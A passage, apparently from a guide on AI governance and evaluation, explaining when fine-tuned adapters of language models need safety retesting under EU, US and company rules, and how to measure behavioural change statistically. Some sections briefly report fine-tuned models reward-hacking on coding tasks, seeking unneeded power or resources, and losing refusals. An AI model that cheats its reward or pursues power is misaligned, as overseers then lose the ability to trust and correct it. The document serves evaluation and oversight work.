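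Their legal argument is weaker than their policy argument. The article of the Act that turns modifiers into providers covers only high-risk systems, so they extend it to general-purpose models by analogy. Their example is a firm that turns an advanced model into a hate-speech chatbot. Without the extension, nobody would have to evaluate the result, because the original provider didn't do the training and the firm wouldn't be a provider. This gap is real, but the Commission chose a test that leaves it open, and a court might leave it open too.

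The scan is also weak in practice because it relies on guessing the effects from the data and the use. It would catch hate speech, but it would probably miss the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues found after training on harmless instructions. Few people reviewing a set of insecure code would have predicted that training on it would lead to hostile answers about unrelated subjects. A scan that included a short run of safety tests would be much more useful.

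Hacker and Holweg also point to liability as a reason to test even when the AI Act doesn't require it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, and member states have until December 2026 to adopt it. A firm that substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer, and may have to pay for injuries, damage to consumers' property or loss of their data. National laws on negligence cover other harms, such as defamation, and apply whether or not the firm is a provider under the AI Act.

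The outcome of a dispute over a harmful output may depend on comparing the adapted model with the base model. The modifier is responsible if only the adapted model produces the output, but the original provider bears at least part of the responsibility if both models do. A modifier should therefore keep a copy of the exact base model and the results of the same tests run on both versions.

### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

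The AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk systems*, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring. A system is the model and everything around it, such as the user interface. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to carry out a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change made after the system is on the market is a *substantial modification* if the initial assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change becomes the provider, and the system needs a new conformity assessment.

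This definition has no compute threshold. Suppose a firm buys a recruitment system and trains a LoRA on its own past hiring decisions. If the adapter makes the system reject more older applicants, it may well affect compliance, even if the training took ten minutes. An adapter that only changes the layout of the system's summaries probably doesn't.

A seller could plan for this by covering customers' adapters in the initial assessment. The Act already allows something similar for systems that keep learning in use, since changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial. But Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, doubt that this can work well for fine-tuning. They know of no technique that guarantees a limit on how much a model's behaviour can change after a given amount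 of training, and they don't expect one soon. A seller would have to test a range of adapters and then set conditions, such as limits on the training data and minimum scores on a fixed set of tests.

A system's purpose can change without any training. In an example from Hacker and Holweg, a personnel department becomes the provider of a high-risk system by using ChatGPT for a first screening of a few candidates. Similarly, an adapter that needed no assessment for summarising meetings would need one if somebody used it to rank employees.

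These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment to the Act has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

### What the Code of Practice requires of the original provider

The most detailed rules on retesting are in the EU Code of Practice's Safety & Security Chapter. They apply to companies that have signed it and have models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting expected there to be 5 to 15 such companies. Signing is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

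Under the Code, one model can have many versions, including versions fine-tuned for different uses. The company must run light tests, which can be automated, at trigger points throughout the model's life. It chooses these points and must justify them in its safety framework. They might depend on time, training computation, stage of development, or how many people have access.

The company must complete a full risk assessment before the model first goes on the market, and repeat it whenever it has good reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such reasons include a serious incident, a discovery that earlier tests were inaccurate, and a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for example through further training, new tools, or more computation for each answer. If the company makes such a material change on purpose, it must finish the new assessment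 before releasing the changed version. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

The Code gives no numerical threshold for "material". A LoRA that makes a model refuse far fewer dangerous requests would surely qualify, while one that teaches it a company's letter format surely wouldn't. The light tests are the obvious way to decide cases in between.

Many small updates could add up to a large change even if none of them is material on its own. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a new report on each company's most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when nothing has changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

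The Code also lets a company skip testing by outside evaluators for a version that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the version must score no higher than the earlier one, apart from negligible differences, on light benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities, and the company must have no reason to expect a new kind of danger or a material increase in risk. Most small adapters should easily meet the benchmark condition. But an adapter can weaken refusals without changing those scores, so a company that relies on this exemption should test refusals too.

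The Code does not require the company to test every customer's adapter. In its own tests, however, the company must use fine-tuning and other elicitation at least as well as the people who might misuse the model could, and its safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. Offering fine-tuning gives customers new ways to change the model, so launching such a service would be a natural trigger point for re-evaluation.

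### Whether a prefix modifies the model

A prefix is hard to classify because it works much like a prompt but comes from training. Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre as outside experts, so it isn't the Commission's position. They list better prompting among the techniques that don't directly modify the underlying model, and prefix-tuning as a form of fine-tuning, which they say does modify it. But they define fine-tuning as modifying some or all of the original model's weights, and neither a prefix nor an unmerged LoRA modifies any of them.

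Classifying models as unmodified or fine-tuned can separate models that behave almost identically. A prefix initialized from real words is at first equivalent to a text prompt, so the model counts as unmodified. After a single training step, it counts as fine-tuned, though its answers may be almost identical. The same problem arises with the trained caches that Eyuboglu and colleagues use for long documents. Training a cache to produce the same answers as a contract pasted into the prompt counts as fine-tuning, but pasting in the contract does not.

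The classification rarely affects whether anyone has to retest. Training a prefix takes about as much computation as training a LoRA on the same data, so it stays far below the one-third threshold. For high-risk systems, the definition refers to a change to the *system*, which can include a new prefix or even a new text prompt. The Code's triggers depend on changes in capabilities and behaviour, whatever caused them. Hacker and Holweg regard new prompts as usually insubstantial changes but would still require a consequence scan.

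Treating a prefix like any other adapter makes the most sense. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest judging a modified model by how much its behaviour has changed, but leave the threshold to policymakers.

### Company policies

The companies that develop the most advanced models also have safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A company generally names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, and promises to test whether its models are approaching them. If they are, the company has to add safeguards. The policies differ on which changes to an existing model require new tests.

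The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the company policies that were current in November 2025, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That version required a comprehensive assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. The second trigger was based on calendar time because Anthropic had no good way to measure how much such improvements add to a model's capabilities.

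OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, then at version 2, covered updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covered major changes in how people could use an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning. Opening a model to customer fine-tuning could therefore require new tests, but the framework did not require them for each customer's adapter. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, then at version 3.0, relied on regular tests for early signs that a model was approaching a dangerous capability.

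Companies revise these policies often, so the details may have changed. Anyone who wants to hold a company to its policy should check the current version for the events that restart testing and for any mention of fine-tuning by customers. Companies that have signed the EU Code must describe the trigger points for light tests in their frameworks.

None of these policies requires a customer to test anything. A developer's terms of use might, so they are also worth reading for anyone who uses a hosted fine-tuning service.

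### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that use more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model, counting any later fine-tuning they do themselves. They must publish a report when they release a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, but it requires these larger developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide what counts as one.

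The LoRA run in the worked example used about 30 million times less computation than SB 53's minimum, so a firm that did this run would have no duties under that law. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also targets the largest developers.

### Who has to retest

| Who | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that adapts someone else's general-purpose model in the EU | More than a third of the original training computation | Document the modification. If the original has systemic risk, also notify the Commission and evaluate the risks. |
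| Anyone who changes a high-risk system in the EU | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the purpose, whatever the size of the adapter | New conformity assessment, once the duties apply in 2027 and 2028 |
| Original provider of a model with systemic risk that has signed the EU Code | The company's own trigger points | Light tests |
| The same provider | A material change in capabilities or behaviour, or other strong reason to doubt the last assessment | Full assessment, finished before release if the change was deliberate |
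| Original provider of any other general-purpose model in the EU | Further training | Update the documentation where the Act requires it. No duty to assess systemic risk. |
| Developer covered by SB 53 in California | A new or substantially modified model | Published report, with a summary of the risk assessment from the largest developers |
| Firm that trains an ordinary LoRA or prefix for a low-risk use | None in these rules | No duty to retest, though the firm may be liable for harm |

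## Choosing how much to retest

Most people who train an adapter have no legal duty to test it again, so they must decide for themselves how much testing is worthwhile. They can retest every adapter, retest only when a trigger applies, or rely on tests that the base model's developer ran in advance after fine-tuning the model as strongly as possible. Each policy misses different problems, so it makes sense to combine them.

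### Three policies

**Retesting every adapter** makes sense because a description of the training doesn't reliably predict what will change. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on harmless data for four chat models and measured how often each model refused harmful requests. Of 16 adapted models, 15 refused less often than before. After training on code, the refusal rate fell by 64.5 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B but by only 0.3 for Qwen3-4B. They ran each training once, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. They advise measuring every model that goes into use.

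The drawback is the amount of work. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends several rounds of training and testing, under the settings a user could choose. With three training runs and two settings, a firm with 100 adapters would need 600 evaluations. It would also get false alarms, because at the usual 5% significance level, about five of 100 unchanged models would appear to have changed on any one test.

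**Retesting on a trigger** saves most of that work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises developers who let anyone download their weights to retest the affected parts after a material change in training data, training method, architecture, tools or form of release. The legal and company triggers work similarly.

This policy fails if the trigger doesn't predict harm, or if nobody knows whether the trigger applies. Someone who downloads an adapter often can't find out what data it was trained on. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines published fine-tunes, only some of which came with notes on safety. A tester who can't tell whether the trigger applies should assume that it does.

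**Testing the base model in advance** puts the work on the developer, who fine-tunes the model to be as dangerous as possible and measures the result. If even that version stays below a danger threshold, versions with ordinary adapters probably will too.

But the study covers only the dangers it tested, and only if the developer's training was at least as good as anyone else's will be. It also provides little evidence about propensities. And if the strongest version turns out to be dangerous, the developer learns that some adapters could be dangerous but not which ones.

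### OpenAI's advance test of gpt-oss

OpenAI did such a study before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated how much harm a skilled, well-funded group could do by training the model further. They made versions that were as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and compared them with other open models and with o3, OpenAI's own closed model. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level at which its policy treats a capability as a serious risk.

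In biology, the training raised scores substantially on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing. The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, the gain was small enough that it could be noise, and every version scored below o3. None of the models could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

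According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in either area. That conclusion contributed to the decision to release the weights.

Someone who trains a small biology adapter on gpt-oss can take some reassurance from this, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge limits to their study. Their training data were fairly small and left out some skills, their tools were simple, and some of the scores were noisy. They also didn't give the other open models the same training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. The study is also more than a year old, so people now have better training methods and data than OpenAI had then.

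Such studies are rare. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. There is also no standard method, and trying every combination of data, learning rate and training length would take too much computation. Most people who adapt an open model therefore can't rely on a test done in advance.

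### Which triggers predict change

The number of added parameters and the amount of training compute are easy to check but predict little about how a model's behavior will change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, kept both the same and varied only the share of subtly harmful answers in the training data, from none to all. Every adapter had rank 16 and learned from answers to the same 6,000 medical questions. Kaplan then asked Qwen3.5-9B questions that gave it a chance to seek resources or influence it didn't need. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on half harmful answers declined that chance 15 percentage points less often than the one trained on correct answers. With all harmful answers, the gap was 43 points.

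An adapter's size may matter more when the data stay the same. Kaplan cites an experiment in which the misalignment of an agent that handles images and text grew steadily with the size of the adapter.

**Data topic** didn't distinguish Kaplan's adapters either, since all the questions were medical. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found that seven were safer, the number expected by chance.

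The topic of the training data is most useful for deciding which tests to run. It had some predictive value in Seth and colleagues' experiment, where training on mathematics lowered refusal rates by at most 5.6 points, while training on general instructions lowered them by 26 to 44. But screening data for suspicious content can miss a problem completely. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), screening by keyword and by meaning gave no warning of a behaviour that reached a rate of 63.4% after training. The paper's own method, which forecasts the effect before training, predicted a rise to only 23.2%.

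Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised training, which is a reason for less concern, but a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan describes work by MacDiarmid and co-authors in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became misaligned on six other evaluations. After further safety training, its chat answers looked fine, but it still misbehaved as an agent. If a model could earn its reward by cheating, that is a good reason to test it on agent tasks. No systematic comparison shows which rewards are riskiest for adapters.

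**Measured change in behaviour** is the most direct trigger, though it is available only after training. One cheap measure is the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same answers:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\text{average of }\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{adapted}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer sampled from the base model. The result is zero if the models behave identically. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the divergence on the new task strongly predicts forgetting on old ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an $R^2$ of 0.96 for this relationship, meaning the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52, or about 27% of the variation.

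The divergence also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Kaplan saw the same problem with measurements of a model's internal state. Training on correct medical advice didn't make the model's behaviour less aligned, but it moved the power-seeking measurement about twice as far as harmful content then did. A large divergence is a reason to look more closely, though a small one is weak evidence that the model is safe.

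**New use or access** changes the consequences of a model's behaviour, even if the model stays the same. Slightly worse medical answers are a minor problem for a firm's programmers but a serious one for patients. This category also includes changes to settings. Kaplan found no detectable difference between the model trained on 75% harmful answers and the one trained on correct answers when reasoning was on, but a 30-point gap when it was off. An operator who turns off reasoning to save money should therefore retest, even without further training.

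| Trigger | When the tester can check it | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters added | Before training | None on its own |
| Compute | Before training | Legal thresholds |
| Data topic | Before training, if the data are available | Choosing which tests to run |
| Reward signal | Before training | Deciding whether to test agent tasks |
| Measured change | After training | Deciding whether to test further |
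| New use or access | Before release | Deciding how much risk is acceptable |

### Two measures of how far a model has moved

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to measure a change in behaviour directly. One compares *capability profiles*. A profile gives a model a level in each of four broad cognitive areas, based on how difficult the questions can get before the model starts to fail. Suppose the base model's profile is (3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 3.5) and the adapted model's is (3.0, 2.4, 2.9, 3.4). The total change is

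$$0+0.1+0.9+0.1=1.1$$

and the largest single change is 0.9.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the total because it covers every area and can accumulate over a series of modifications. But the total can hide a large change in one ability, which matters for safety. If all four levels moved by 0.3, the total would be 1.2, more than in the example, although no ability had changed much. Someone looking for a jump in one ability should also check the largest single change.

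The other measure compares the two models' answers question by question. It is called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, and comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. For multiple-choice questions,

$$\text{CAPA}=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models choose the same option and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

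Suppose both models answer 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Unrelated models would both be right on 36% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on about 5%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.41. If the two models give the same answer to 90% of the questions, CAPA is 0.83. If they agree on only 70%, it is 0.49. The accuracy is the same in both cases, and the capability profiles could be too. CAPA can therefore detect that a model now gets some questions right and others of the same difficulty wrong, or that it has switched from one wrong answer to another.

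The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it can give a low score even when a model hasn't changed. Suppose a model gives 70% to the right option and 10% to each of three wrong ones on every question. Its observed agreement with itself is $0.7^2+3\times0.1^2=0.52$. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. A tester should therefore calculate the base model's score against itself first, or count only each model's top answer.

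Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either measure. They prefer profiles to CAPA for deciding when a modified model counts as a new one, because the law defines general-purpose models by their breadth and because CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions.

That preference doesn't suit a narrow dangerous skill. An adapter could make a model much better at one hazardous laboratory technique and barely move its level in any of four broad areas. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that profiles are unsuitable for detecting improvement on a few specific tasks. CAPA can detect the change if the questions are about that technique, but a lower score shows only that the answers changed, not whether they improved. Testing the skill itself and comparing the scores is simpler.

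### How many questions a small retest needs

Suppose a base model gets 300 of 500 questions right (60%) and the adapted model gets 315 right (63%). If the two runs used different questions, or the tester kept only the totals, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{500}+\frac{0.63\times0.37}{500}}\approx0.031$$

or 3.1 percentage points. A rise of 3 points is then well within the noise.

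If both models answered the same questions and the tester kept every answer, a better calculation is possible. Suppose the adapted model gained 40 answers that the base model got wrong and lost 25 that it got right. The other 435 questions say nothing about which model is better. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, asks whether a split of 40 to 25 could be chance:

$$z=\frac{40-25}{\sqrt{40+25}}\approx1.9$$

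This is just short of 1.96, the usual cutoff for significance at the 5% level, although the same data showed almost nothing in the earlier calculation. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, $z$ would be 2.6.

The 25 lost answers matter too. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which tracks how revised prompts change a model's answers, describes how gains and losses can cancel out and leave the average nearly unchanged. Here, 13% of the answers changed between right and wrong, but the score rose by only 3 points. If most of the losses were about, say, drug doses, the higher average would not make up for them.

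A report of "no change" should state how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan uses 2.8 standard errors, the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time. The paired standard error in the example is about 1.6 points, so this retest would reliably detect only changes of about 4.5 points or more.

Kaplan adds two precautions. Testers should run the unchanged model twice, because differences between those runs show how much apparent change is noise. They should also count paraphrases of one question as one question, because asking 30 questions in six wordings each gives much less information than asking 180 separate questions.

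### A staged procedure

Testers can run quick tests on every adapter to find which ones need more extensive tests. Before seeing any scores, they should decide what result would lead to the next stage.

1. **Quick comparison, for every adapter.** Run the base and adapted models on the same few hundred general questions, some ordinary text, harmful requests and open questions. If users can switch reasoning on and off, test both settings. Keep all the answers, and read some of them to rule out false alarms from automated judges.
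2. **Targeted tests.** Run these if the quick comparison shows a change larger than the noise, or if the data, the reward or the planned use points to a particular danger. Measure each behaviour separately, because an average can hide a large change in one of them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) does this for eight behaviours and also records capability and refusals, which helps to distinguish a worse attitude from lower competence.
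3. **Full evaluation.** Run this if the targeted tests find a serious danger that earlier tests of the base model don't cover. It should include strong elicitation, realistic tools and, where possible, outside experts.

An adapter can skip the first stage if its purpose is already a reason for concern. In Seth and colleagues' work, a credit-risk model's refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5% after training on 1,035 loan decisions. But on prompts designed to make it break fair-lending rules, it no longer refused at all, and 96% of its answers used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision. The base model had refused only 8% of these prompts, and 67% of its answers were biased. A quick general comparison would have missed both the base model's weakness on fair lending and the decline after training.

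### The procedure applied to three adapters

**A house writing style.** A firm trains a LoRA on its press releases, and its staff use the model to redraft text. The quick comparison is usually enough. The firm should check that the model still follows instructions and doesn't add facts to the text. A moderate fall in refusals may be acceptable when only a few employees use the model, since they could write the same text themselves. If the firm later puts the model on its public website, the wider access is a reason to run targeted safety tests, because training on general instructions greatly reduced refusals in Seth and colleagues' experiment.

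Suppose a school publisher trains an adapter on worked chemistry problems to build a tutor. The publisher needs to run targeted tests even if the quick comparison finds nothing, because the topic is close to dangerous knowledge and the users are students. It should check a sample of the training answers for subtle errors. It should then test the model with unsafe requests about chemicals and with harmless questions that sound dangerous, since a chemistry tutor has to be able to discuss topics like acids.

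Refusals and knowledge need separate tests, because a model that refuses can still have learned something dangerous. It is safer to test for dangerous knowledge with harmless questions that require the same knowledge, and most of OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss were of this kind. If the adapted model does no better than the base model on advanced versions of these questions, and the developer has already tested the base model for chemical risks, the publisher can stop testing. If it clearly improves in an area relevant to weapons, it needs a full evaluation by people with the right expertise.

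**Reinforcement learning on security tasks.** A company trains an adapter by rewarding the model for breaking into test systems, so that the company can find weaknesses in its own software. The adapter should go straight to targeted tests, before anyone outside the project can use it, because the training rewards a dangerous skill, the model works with tools, and the reward could teach it to cheat. The tests should include agent tasks unrelated to security.

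The company can measure the gain with the many-samples test. OpenAI's small gains in cybersecurity are a poor guide to what this training will do, because they came from a 2025 model that already had extensive training as an agent. If the adapter makes attacks much more reliable, or the company wants to publish it, a full evaluation is justified. If the adapter stays on an isolated network with a few specialists, strict access control can replace some of the testing.

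### Combined adapters and new base models

Two adapters that each passed their tests can still cause problems together. If someone attaches both to a layer, the layer computes

$$h=Wx+\frac{\alpha_1}{r_1}B_1A_1x+\frac{\alpha_2}{r_2}B_2A_2x$$

Within this one layer, the corrections add up. But their sum changes the vectors that reach the next layer, so each adapter there receives inputs that did not occur in its training. The combined effect on the model's answers can therefore be larger or smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, or different in kind.

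Casper and colleagues note that merging models can weaken their safety, and that research on tracing a model's origins has mostly not covered models derived from several others. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since 20 adapters make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It is more practical to allow only certain combinations and use the quick comparison to check each one against the base model and each of its adapters alone.

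When a firm trains adapters one after another, it should always measure change from the original base model, not from the previous version. Suppose it retests only when a capability profile moves by more than 1.0 in total. If each version is compared with the previous one, two successive updates of 0.8 would not trigger a retest, although the model may have moved by 1.6.

Moving an adapter to another base model requires at least a new quick comparison. The file may load without an error if the matrices have the same shape, but training fitted the correction to the old weights. Even a new adapter trained on the same data can behave very differently on another base model, as in the code results for Llama and Qwen. The new base model, without the adapter, becomes the baseline. Any advance testing of the old base model no longer applies, so the tester has to find out whether the new one was also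 tested in advance.
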